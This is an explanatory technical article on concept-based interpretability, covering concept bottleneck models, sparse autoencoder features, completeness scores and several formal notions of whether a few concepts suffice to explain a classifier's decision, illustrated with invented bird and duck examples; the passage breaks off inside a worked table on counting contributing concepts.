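# Whether a few concepts suffice to explain a model's decisions: tests on concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoder features

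## Concept bottlenecks, sparse autoencoders and the question of sufficiency

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It explains a decision by listing a few properties of the input that a person can name, called concepts, each with a number for how much it affected the decision. A sufficiency test checks whether the listed concepts alone would have been enough to produce that decision.

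A few concepts can supply most of the score for a classifier's chosen label and still not be enough to reproduce the choice. Suppose a classifier scores each bird species by adding up contributions from a few hundred concepts, and it labels a photograph "chipping sparrow" with a score of 6.5. The explanation lists five concepts that supply 6.0 of those points, or 92%: rufous crown, white eyebrow, black line through the eye, plain grey breast and notched tail. The American tree sparrow has a rufous crown too. If the same five concepts give that species 6.2 points and everything else adds only 0.1, the chipping sparrow wins on the full totals, 6.5 to 6.3, but loses on the five concepts alone, 6.0 to 6.2. These numbers are invented, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows an explanation of this form for a bird photograph,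 from a model with 278 concepts, and describes the decision as largely explained by the top four or five.

### Concept bottleneck models

The question is easiest to pose for a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier whose last step uses only concept values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this older idea its current name and a standard form, f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k numbers, one per concept, and f turns those numbers into a label. The paper's main bird experiment used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with k = 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In that experiment, g was a fine-tuned image network and f was a single linear layer.

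They trained the pair in three ways:

- **Independent.** f learns from the annotated concept values and g learns separately to predict those values. At test time f has to work with g's predictions, which it never met in training.
- **Sequential.** g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint.** Both learn at once, on a loss that adds the label error to λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero this becomes an ordinary black-box network.

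On the bird task, the error rates were 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% respectively, against 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training closes more than half of the gap because it can adjust the concept values to help predict the label. However, on a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues took a joint model with a very small λ and replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. Its error went up slightly, so the values in the bottleneck no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

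Concept values can also be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft. A soft value is either a probability or the logit, the unbounded score from which the model computes that probability. Logits of 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.998. Both round to a hard 1, but f can produce different outputs for them if it receives the soft values. Koh and colleagues fed logits to f in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that converting logits to probabilities makes training harder, since in principle a probability carries the same information as its logit.

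Accuracy falls much further when the concept values are made fully hard. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck that scores a class by matching the image's concept values against concept values computed from the class name. When the researchers replaced the soft image values with yes-or-no concept labels, accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 81.7% to 49.4%. Some of that loss comes from gaps in the labels and from giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the strength of an activation clearly also carried information that its presence alone did not. When soft values carry information about the class label beyond what the concept names mean, researchers call this leakage.

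Koh and colleagues took their concepts from human annotations, which they cleaned by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 values, so the annotations come close to encoding the species itself.

An easier way to get concepts is to ask a language model what one would expect to see for each class. When Shi and colleagues ran their generation procedure five times on one dataset, the lists had an average overlap of 0.48, where 1 would mean they were identical. De Santis and colleagues, working on skin lesions, found entries such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

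The remaining route is to look for concepts that the backbone (the underlying trained network) has already learned. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that these variants share one structure. Each represents concepts as directions in the backbone's activation space, but they choose those directions differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

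A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions without labels. The backbone turns an image into a vector of activations a, and single entries of that vector often respond to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. De Santis and colleagues use the standard version, which in simplified notation is

h = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), â = Dh + b.

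The encoder E produces one activation per dictionary entry, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder D multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to give the reconstruction â. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, ‖a − â‖² + μ‖h‖₁. The penalty pushes most entries of h to exactly zero.

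A toy case with three activations and four dictionary entries shows the steps. Let a = (2.0, 2.5, 1.2), and let the directions be (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Let the encoder use the same directions, with b = 0 and every entry of c equal to −0.2.

1. Multiplying a by each direction gives 3.2, 0.1, 1.2 and −1.2.
2. Adding the offset and applying ReLU gives h = (3.0, 0, 1.0, 0), so two features are active.
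3. The decoder returns 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.0).
4. The reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), a vector of length 0.3. With μ = 0.01 the loss is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

The offset that turned off the weak second feature also reduced the two strong ones, so the reconstruction loses a little of the original vector. This loss can change the decision. Suppose the backbone's final layer has weights (2, −2, 1) and outputs "sparrow" when the weighted sum is positive. The sum is 0.2 for the original vector and −0.2 for the reconstruction, so only the original is classified as a sparrow.

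Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that the typical change in output is at most the typical reconstruction error multiplied by the steepest slope of the layers above. Here that limit is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the actual change was 0.4. On a ResNet-50, a common image network, they found changes of about a tenth to a quarter of the limit, depending on the layer. The bird SAE of De Santis and colleagues also did little damage. It had 512 features, with fewer than eight active on an average image, and its reconstructions recovered about 98% of the backbone's accuracy.

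Low reconstruction error does not determine which features a dictionary contains. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation produce very different dictionaries with similar error. An explanation that uses five concepts is therefore always relative to the particular dictionary they came from.

SAE features can serve directly as a bottleneck's concepts, with h as the concept vector and f trained on it. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small selection of features. De Santis and colleagues use a less direct method because they regard a feature's name as a guess about what the feature responds to. A language model that can process images names each feature and marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and a new g learns from those marks. This ties the concept values more closely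 to their names, but the finished bottleneck no longer contains the backbone's own features, so its explanations are of a new classifier.

### The label, the output and the computation

Recovering a model's decision can mean matching the correct label, the model's own answer, or the computation that produced that answer. Label accuracy measures the first, and agreement measures the second. People often report label accuracy and discuss it as if it were agreement, though the two can differ greatly.

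If a model and a concept-only predictor are each 90% accurate on the same yes-or-no questions, they can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. Suppose there are 100 questions. If the model errs on questions 1 to 10 and the predictor on questions 11 to 20, they disagree on 20 questions. If both err on the same ten, they never disagree. If their errors are statistically independent, the expected number of disagreements is 18.

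The rate at which two predictors disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong whenever their answers differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) states this for any number of classes, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives the two-class case from the triangle inequality. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained one network design five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, varying only the random elements of training. Each run was about 91.7% accurate, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of the images, roughly half the maximum. We therefore can't assume that a concept-only predictor of equal accuracy will match a network more closely than a retrained copy of that network does.

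For each ImageNet picture, Shi and colleagues deleted the concepts that their annotation procedure had never checked for in that picture. In one version of the model, accuracy fell only from 81.44% to 80.86%, but 30.63% of the predictions changed. Measuring agreement between the predictions before and after the deletion therefore shows an effect on the model's decisions that label accuracy barely reflects.

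A concept-only predictor that is more accurate than the model it explains cannot match all of the model's decisions. If the predictor is right on 93% of inputs and the model on 90%, they must differ on at least 3%. Some methods use both the model's outputs and the true labels as targets. Stammer and colleagues choose SAE features by how well they account for the outputs of a black-box teacher, then train the final predictor on the true labels.

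Even if a concept-based predictor always agrees with a model, the two may compute their answers differently. Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training. A network could then identify the species from the scenery, while a predictor built on plumage could give the same answers from the bird. Their outputs would not distinguish them until the backgrounds changed. When Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds at test time, the standard network's error was 62.7% and the joint bottleneck's was 48.2%. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, similarly note that an SAE feature can be a useful predictor without being a variable that the model uses.

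### Refitting and masking

To find out what a few concepts can do alone, a tester has to remove the others. The tester can do this by refitting, which means training a new predictor on only the remaining concepts, or by masking, which means setting the unwanted concept values to zero or an average and rerunning the original model.

Shi and colleagues did both with the same ranked lists of concepts. The figures are label accuracies in per cent.

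| Dataset | Concepts kept | Retrained | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 50 | 38.62 | 10.10 |
| CUB | 100 | 48.08 | 18.76 |
| CUB | 200 | 60.16 | 48.62 |
| CUB | all 370 | 76.46 | 76.46 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.33 | 63.93 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.54 | 76.56 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.38 | 81.75 |
| ImageNet | all 4,751 | 81.74 | 81.74 |

The top 50 bird concepts support half of the full accuracy with retraining, but only about an eighth with masking. Retraining can adjust how the remaining concepts are used to compensate partly for the missing ones. It therefore measures what information the concepts contain about the target, including information that the original model may have ignored. Masking keeps the original model's parameters, which is desirable when explaining that model. But it also sets most entries of the concept vector to zero, which may be unlike any input in training, so the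 drop to 10% may partly reflect the unusual input.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the best possible refitted predictor recovers the model's outputs at least as well as the model's own final layers do, because those layers are among the candidates. Refitting did worse in the ImageNet row at 2,000 concepts, but this does not contradict the theorem. Shi and colleagues scored against labels rather than the model's outputs and also retrained the concept layers, and a real training run may not find the best predictor.

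It also matters whether the tester fixes one list of concepts for the whole dataset or picks them afresh for each image. In a separate masking test on CUB, Shi and colleagues kept only the concepts that contributed most to each image's score. Accuracy was 40.36% with one concept, 72.59% with three, and 76.46% with five, the same as the full model. A fixed list of 50 concepts gave 10.10%. The model's design nearly guarantees full recovery at five, because it computes each class score from the five largest contributions to that class, none of them negative. Keeping the five for the predicted class leaves its score essentially unchanged and can lower the other classes' scores but not raise them. The result for three concepts is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it.

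## What it means for a few concepts to be sufficient

Researchers call a set of concepts sufficient in four different senses, and a set can pass in one sense and fail in another:

- **Statistical.** Anyone who knows the concepts' values can work out the output.
- **Probabilistic.** If those values stay fixed while the other concepts vary, the output stays the same with at least some chosen probability.
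- **Logical.** If those values stay fixed, the output stays the same whatever values the other concepts take.
- **Interventional.** The output survives when a tester changes the other concepts inside the model.

A small invented model shows how the four differ. It detects ducks from three yes-or-no concepts: webbed feet (A), on water (B) and flat bill (C). It outputs 1, for "duck", when (A and B) or C is true. In its dataset, every bird with webbed feet has a flat bill and no other bird does, so C always equals A. That leaves four combinations of (A, B, C), which we assume are equally common. The output is 0 for (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), and 1 for (1,0,1) and (1,1,1).

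The output equals A in all four cases, so A alone predicts it. But a gull standing on a beach has webbed feet and no flat bill. For the gull, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0, and the model outputs 0.

### The completeness score

In statistics, a summary of some data is sufficient for a quantity if the full data contain no further information about that quantity. For a fixed model, a set of concepts is sufficient if any two inputs with the same concept values get the same output. This requirement applies to the set of concepts as a whole. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts can each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered.

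Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number. They split a model f into lower layers, which produce activations, and upper layers h, which turn activations into class probabilities. Each concept is a direction in activation space. Its value on one part of the input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, is the inner product of that part's activation with the direction, or zero if the product falls below a threshold. Let v(x) be the list of these values, rescaled to a standard length. A new function g then learns to turn v(x) back into activations, which go into the unchanged upper layers. The completeness score is

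η = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) picks y] − r) / (P[f(x) picks y] − r),

where y is the label and r is the accuracy of random guessing. If the model is 90% accurate, chance is 50% and the best predictor built on the concepts reaches 86%, the score is (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.9.

In practice g was a small network with 500 hidden units, so the computed score can fall short of the true maximum. The procedure is a partial refit, because it trains g but keeps the model's own upper layers. Yeh and colleagues chose this partly to save computation and partly to make the score depend on the model's parameters. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, four concepts scored 0.97 for a model with 90% accuracy. Since chance is 50%, this score means the four concepts gave about 88.8% accuracy.

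The score of a set doesn't follow from the scores of its members. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its m binary inputs are 1. If each input is an independent fair coin flip, all m together score 1, but any m − 1 of them score 0, because the missing input decides whether the count is odd.

### Labels or outputs as the target

Yeh and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well concepts recover the model's prediction, but y in their formula is the correct label from the dataset, as Kůr and colleagues also note. On a two-class task, a predictor with 86% accuracy and a model with 90% can disagree on anywhere from 4% to 24% of inputs. With chance at 50%, the label-based score is 0.9 in every case. Scoring the same predictor against the model's outputs gives (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5, which can be anything from 0.52 to 0.92. The label-based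 score can also exceed 1, since g may learn to correct some of the model's mistakes.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the labels with the model's outputs. If we want to know how an applicant's profession affects a loan model, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan.

Other researchers define sufficiency relative to the correct label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats it as a property of everything in the bottleneck, meaning the concepts C plus any residual information R. The representation is sufficient when I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). This means that, given the concepts, R provides about as much information about the label Y as the whole input X would. R cannot provide more, since the model computes it from X. A bottleneck can therefore be sufficient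 in this sense even if its named concepts alone are not.

Even when the target is the model's outputs, a high score shows only that the concepts contain the information needed to predict them. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a model whose final layer receives some concepts plus one unlabelled neuron. If the neuron's value follows from the concepts, the completeness score is 1, no matter how much the decision relies on the neuron. The duck detector has the same problem on a smaller scale. A gets a perfect score because C can be inferred from it, but C produces the output on the photographs of ducks on land.

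### A closed form for one binary concept

Computing the score normally requires training g. Feng and colleagues show that this is unnecessary for a single yes-or-no concept c and a two-class model h, if we code both as −1 or +1 and use the model's outputs as the target. The best accuracy obtainable from the concept is then

S = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ), summed over ℓ = −1 and +1.

For each value of the concept, the best guess is whichever output the model gives more often. If the model outputs +1 with probability p for that value, the guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which equals ½ + ½|2p − 1|. Here 2p − 1 is the average of h for that value, so averaging this probability over the concept's two values, weighted by how common each is, gives the formula.

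For example, suppose 30% of images show stripes, and the model labels 80% of those and 10% of the rest "zebra". The two averages are 0.6 and −0.8, so S = ½ + ½(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.87. In the duck detector, A and C each give S = 1. B gives S = ½, because the output is 0 as often as it is 1, whether or not the bird is on water.

To get the completeness score from S, we subtract the chance level and rescale. The choice of chance level can change the conclusion. Suppose the model outputs +1 for 10% of images regardless of the concept. The concept then contains no information about the output, so its score should be 0. Always guessing −1 is right 90% of the time, so S = 0.9. If we set chance at 50%, the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If we instead set chance at the accuracy of always guessing the most common output, the score is 0.

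Feng and colleagues also use averages of this kind to separate sufficiency from necessity. They measure sufficiency by E[h | c = 1], which is high if the model gives the class whenever the concept is present, and necessity by E[c | h = 1], which is high if the concept is present whenever the model gives the class. "Persian cat" is sufficient for the class "cat family" but not necessary for it. Both averages depend on which inputs are in the data. For example, webbed feet count as necessary for the output "duck" if every bird in the data that the model labels "duck" has them, even though the model would also give that label to a bird with a flat bill and no webbed feet.

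### Reconstruction error as a limit on incompleteness

For concepts that come from an autoencoder, Kůr and colleagues give a guarantee that requires no search for the best predictor. They measure how far the concepts fall short against the model's numerical outputs. Let C(x) be the concept values for input x, and let q be any function from concept values to outputs. Incompleteness is the smallest gap between f(x) and q(C(x)) that any q can achieve, where the gap is a root mean square over inputs. They prove that

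incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The fidelity error is the difference between the model's original output and the output its upper layers produce from the reconstructed activation. The chain combines two results from the previous section. The best refitted predictor does at least as well as those layers, and the layers magnify the reconstruction error by at most a factor of L, their steepest slope.

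The theorem assumes that all errors are finite and measured on the same input distribution, and that L, the limit on the slope, is finite. ReLU networks have a finite L, but for a deep stack, multiplying the layers' separate limits can give a value much larger than necessary. If the reconstruction is exact, incompleteness is zero whatever the slope.

On ResNet-50, the output changed far less than the bound allows. Kůr and colleagues found that most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the class scores. After the last convolutional stage, errors at different image positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged over positions. The first inequality was much tighter. Refitted predictors reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the model's own upper layers were already close to the best q the researchers could find.

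A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the concepts retain the information needed for the output, but a large error doesn't mean they have lost it. An autoencoder that kept only A from the duck detector would lose B, but its incompleteness on the data would still be zero. The bound applies to the concepts the decoder uses, so if an explanation lists five of 512 features, the relevant error is that of a reconstruction from those five.

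### Keeping the output with a given probability

The probabilistic sense applies to a particular input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set S of features δ-sufficient for an input x if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input from a distribution D. With δ = 0.95, for example, at least 95% of inputs that share the chosen values must get the same output.

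The probability depends heavily on D. Consider the duck on water, (1,1,1), when only A = 1 is fixed. If D is the dataset, C is always 1 as well and the output never changes, so the probability is 1. If each concept is instead an independent fair coin flip, the output is 1 unless B and C are both 0, so the probability is 0.75.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue for using the data distribution. They object that many explanation methods test a model on altered inputs that are very unlikely or impossible, and we may not care what the model does with those. Using the data distribution is reasonable if the aim is to predict the model's behaviour on more data of the same kind, but it hides the model's dependence on C, which matters when the model is given a photograph of a gull.

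Wang and colleagues call this probability the same-decision probability. It doesn't reflect how confident the model is, because an output just over the decision threshold counts the same as one at 0.99. They therefore choose features by the expected prediction, the model's average output when the chosen values stay fixed. The expected prediction also gives a lower bound on the same-decision probability. If T is the threshold and U is the highest output possible with those values fixed, the bound is (expected prediction − T) / (U − T). With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.8, the same-decision probability is at least 0.6.

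Fixing more concepts can lower the probability. Consider the duck on land, (1,0,1), with independent coin flips. If we fix nothing, five of the eight combinations give output 1, so the probability is 62.5%. If we fix B = 0, the output is 1 only when C is 1, and the probability falls to 50%. As a result, a procedure that searches for a small set by discarding concepts one at a time can stop when no single concept can be removed, even though two could be removed together.

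Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if we average the probability over all inputs, because the average never falls as the set grows. This average is stricter than the accuracy of the best predictor. If fixing S leaves a 90–10 split between two outputs, the best guess is right 90% of the time, but two random inputs that share those values get the same output only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

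### Explanations that force the output

In the logical sense, a set of concepts is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output the same for every possible setting of the other concepts. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such a set a sufficient reason and notes that one decision can have several. Researchers now compute these explanations over the concepts of vision models as well as over raw input features.

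The duck on water, (1,1,1), has two abductive explanations. A flat bill forces the output 1 by itself, so {C} is one. Webbed feet and water together also force it, but neither does so alone, so {A,B} is the other. A simple procedure finds one of these by starting with all three concepts and dropping each in turn if the rest still force the output. It ends with {C} if it tries A, then B, then C, and with {A,B} if it tries C first. Both are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped, but only {C} is the smallest possible explanation.

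*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same rule as its running example and works through the input (1,0,0), which corresponds to the gull on the beach. The only abductive explanation for that input is {B,C}, meaning that the absence of water and of a flat bill forces the output 0.

A concept is logically necessary for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient set. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a concept is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the output. B and C are each necessary for the gull. No concept is necessary for the duck on water, since its two explanations share no concept. Bassan, Amir and Katz also show that the number of minimal explanations for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least six of its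 eleven concepts are present. If all eleven are present, any six of them form an abductive explanation, so there are 462 explanations and no necessary concept.

Checking whether fixing a given set of concepts forces a neural network's output is computationally hard in the worst case. It is much easier for a linear two-class model, and many concept bottlenecks end in a linear step. For such a model, the tester can rank the concepts by how far changing each one could move the score toward the other class, then fix them in that order until no values of the remaining concepts can flip the decision.

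The logical definition normally covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, leave the classifier's output undefined on impossible inputs and show that the resulting explanations are never longer and sometimes shorter. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) restricts the definition in the same way. For the duck on water, if we allow only inputs where C equals A, the abductive explanations become {A} and {C}, and {A,B} is no longer minimal because B is unnecessary. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring such dependencies can produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant.

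Whether to impose a constraint depends on why it holds. A bird that is black all over can't have a white breast, so we can safely exclude that combination. But the link between webbed feet and flat bills is an accident of the dataset. If we build it into the definition, A again counts as fully sufficient, and we get no warning about the gull. For the same reason, a probability of 1 under the data distribution is a logical guarantee only if every combination of values can occur in the data.

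### Changing the other concepts inside the model

Masking is one kind of interventional test. The tester can replace the unwanted values with zeros, averages or values from another input. Researchers studying language models usually report faithfulness, which is how much of the original behaviour remains.

For the duck on water, keeping A and setting B and C to zero changes the output to 0, so A is not sufficient by this test. If B and C instead take their values from a randomly chosen bird in the dataset, the output stays the same 75% of the time. The table compares several sets of concepts for this input. The first column gives the best accuracy each set can reach in predicting the model's outputs over the whole dataset.

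| Concepts kept | Best accuracy on the data | Output stays 1, others independent coin flips | Forces the output | Output with the rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 75% | no | 0 |
| B | 50% | 75% | no | 0 |
| C | 100% | 100% | yes | 1 |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | yes | 1 |

A set of concepts that forces the output passes any intervention that uses allowed values, but a set that passes may not force the output, because a tester tries only some replacements. For example, if B and C come from a bird of another species on water, (0,1,0), the output stays at 1 and A passes. The duck detector outputs 0 when all its concepts are zero, so if the test replaces concepts with zeros, even the empty set passes for any input with output 0. A test with zeros is therefore informative only when the original output differs from the output for all zeros.

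Keeping only one concept and removing only that concept can also give opposite results. Kůr and colleagues define insertion as the change in output when we add a single concept to an all-zero baseline, and occlusion as the change when we remove it from the full set. Insertion tests whether the concept is sufficient, and occlusion tests whether it is necessary. For the duck on water, inserting C raises the output from 0 to 1, while removing C changes nothing because A and B still produce a 1. The two measures differ here because the rule contains "and" and "or". They are always equal when the output is a linear function of the concept values plus a constant, as with the class scores of a bottleneck with a linear final layer.

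Some work uses "sufficiency" to mean concepts' ability to change a decision, whereas the interventional test above measures their ability to preserve one. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) measures the probability that the model would have given a different, specified output if certain concepts had taken other values. For a bird with none of the three properties, setting C = 1 is enough to produce "duck", but setting A = 1 is not. The effect also depends on where the change is made. If one gene gave birds both webbed feet and flat bills, changing the gene would change both A and C, but changing A inside the model would not change C.

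In an experiment of this kind, Yeh and colleagues added five short phrases typical of one concept to the end of every film review in the test set. The model's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for a concept associated with words such as "worst" and "awful", and rose to 0.678 for one associated with "excellent" and "perfect". These changes show that the concepts affect the output, but not that they are enough to preserve a decision, because the rest of each review was still there.

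### Sets for a task, a class and one input

A set of concepts can be sufficient for a whole task, for one class or for a single input. To be sufficient for the whole task in the logical sense, a set must determine the output for every input. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2024 that exactly one minimal set of this kind exists if all combinations of values are possible. It contains every concept that is necessary for at least one input. For the duck detector, this set is {A,B,C}, although no single input needs more than two concepts.

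Even if each input has a small sufficient set, the union of these sets may contain every concept the model has. This union is sufficient for the whole task. A task can also have more than one minimal set when some combinations of concepts are impossible. For example, if C always equals A in the duck task, {A} and {C} are both minimal sets for the whole task, though they share no concepts.

The completeness score normally covers a whole task, so it doesn't show which classes lose accuracy. Yeh and colleagues also define a version for one class. It uses the same g and measures accuracy only on inputs with that class label, but the denominator still uses the model's accuracy on all classes. Suppose the predictor with 86% accuracy is right on 96% of positive reviews and 76% of negative ones, with equal numbers of each. The class scores are (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.15 and (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.65.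 Their average is 0.9, the same as the overall score. The model's accuracy on positive reviews may be higher than its overall 90%, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that the predictor is more accurate than the model on that class.

A completeness score would be meaningless for a single input, because a predictor that always gives the same answer can match one output perfectly without using any concepts. Anyone who claims that five concepts were enough for a particular decision therefore has to specify what happens to the other concepts, as in the probabilistic, logical and interventional definitions.

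## Classifiers trained to use a few concepts per class

Researchers limit the number of concepts a classifier uses for each class by training the final layer of a concept bottleneck so that most of its weights are exactly zero. A concept with zero weight for a class can't affect that class's score, so a tester doesn't have to decide whether to mask it, average it or vary it.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) built GLM-SAGA, the solver that most of this work uses. They froze an ordinary network, took the activations before its final layer as features, and used GLM-SAGA to fit a new, much sparser final layer to them. Later researchers replaced the raw activations with concept values.

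### How the penalty sets weights to zero

The final layer gives class r the score b_r + Σ W_rk z_k, summed over concepts k, where z_k is the value of concept k, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. Because the mean is 0, deleting a weight has the same effect on that class's score as replacing the concept's value with its training average.

Training minimises

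cross-entropy + λ [ (1 − α) · ½‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁ ].

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. ‖W‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Statisticians call the mixture of these two penalties an elastic net. Bottleneck researchers commonly set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely the ‖W‖₁ term.

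The absolute-value part is what produces zeros. The pull of a squared penalty weakens as a weight gets smaller, so the weight shrinks but rarely vanishes. The absolute-value penalty pulls with the same force, λα, on a weight of any size. A weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the cross-entropy by more than λα per unit. GLM-SAGA implements this with a correction after every gradient step. With step size γ, let t = γλα and u = γλ(1 − α). The correction replaces a weight w with

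- (w − t) / (1 + u) if w is above t,
- (w + t) / (1 + u) if w is below −t,
- 0 otherwise.

With γ = 1, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, t is 0.099 and u is 0.001. A weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.40, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.

The small squared part matters when two concepts carry the same information. In the duck dataset, webbed feet and flat bills always occur together. Dividing a positive weight between them in any proportion gives the same predictions and the same sum of absolute values, but an even split gives the smallest sum of squares. An elastic net fitted to this dataset would therefore weight the two equally, even though the original detector outputs "duck" for a flat bill alone but not for webbed feet alone.

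Researchers tune λ to reach a target number of concepts. They start with a value so high that every weight is zero and only the constants b_r remain. Then they lower λ in small steps, starting each fit from the previous solution, which produces a series of classifiers that generally use more and more concepts. Wong and colleagues used 100 steps, ending at a thousandth of the starting value. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, used 50 steps, picked the classifier closest to their target, and deleted its smallest weights until the count was exact.

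When a classifier uses about 30 concepts per class, its accuracy falls modestly. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate concepts for *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They then trained a layer whose outputs track how well each concept's text matches the image, as measured by CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Their model, LF-CBM, had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet it was 71.95% accurate, against 76.13% for the standard network. A sparse layer fitted directly to the backbone's activations reached 74.35%, so less than half of the drop in accuracy came from sparsity and the rest from switching to named concepts.

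In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) limited an ImageNet network to an average of at most five features per class, a number they chose because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. With the features themselves unchanged, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 58.0%. They then fixed the sparse layer and trained the rest of the network further so that the features could adapt to it. This training, together with an extra loss term that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image, raised accuracy to 76.7%. Five features per class can therefore be enough to classify ImageNet, but only in a network adjusted for the purpose.

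### Counting concepts with NEC and NCC

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) so that researchers could compare bottlenecks at equal sparsity. For C classes, it is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_r Σ_k 1[W_rk ≠ 0],

where the bracket counts 1 for each nonzero weight. They mostly report accuracy at NEC = 5, but practice varies. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at about 30.

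An invented classifier with three classes and four concepts shows the calculation.

| Class | Streaked breast | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Grey wings | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gull | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Duck | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 |

There are eight nonzero weights and three classes, so NEC = 8/3, or about 2.67. The calculation does not use the images. The weight of 0.1 counts as much as the weight of 3.0, even if the smaller weight never makes a noticeable difference.

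The number of contributing concepts (NCC), which De Santis and colleagues proposed, depends on the images as well. For image i and class r, the absolute contribution of concept k is u_k = |W_rk z_k|. Let κ_ir be the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total. NCC is the average of κ over all N images and all classes:

NCC_τ = (1/NC) Σ_i Σ_r κ_ir.

De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Suppose the classifier above receives a photograph of a duck whose feet are mostly under water, and the concept values, in column order, are −0.5, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.2.

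| Class | Absolute contributions, largest first | 95% of the total | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1.0, 0.2, 0.02 | 1.16 | 2 |
| Gull | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Duck | 6.0, 0.2 | 5.89 | 1 |

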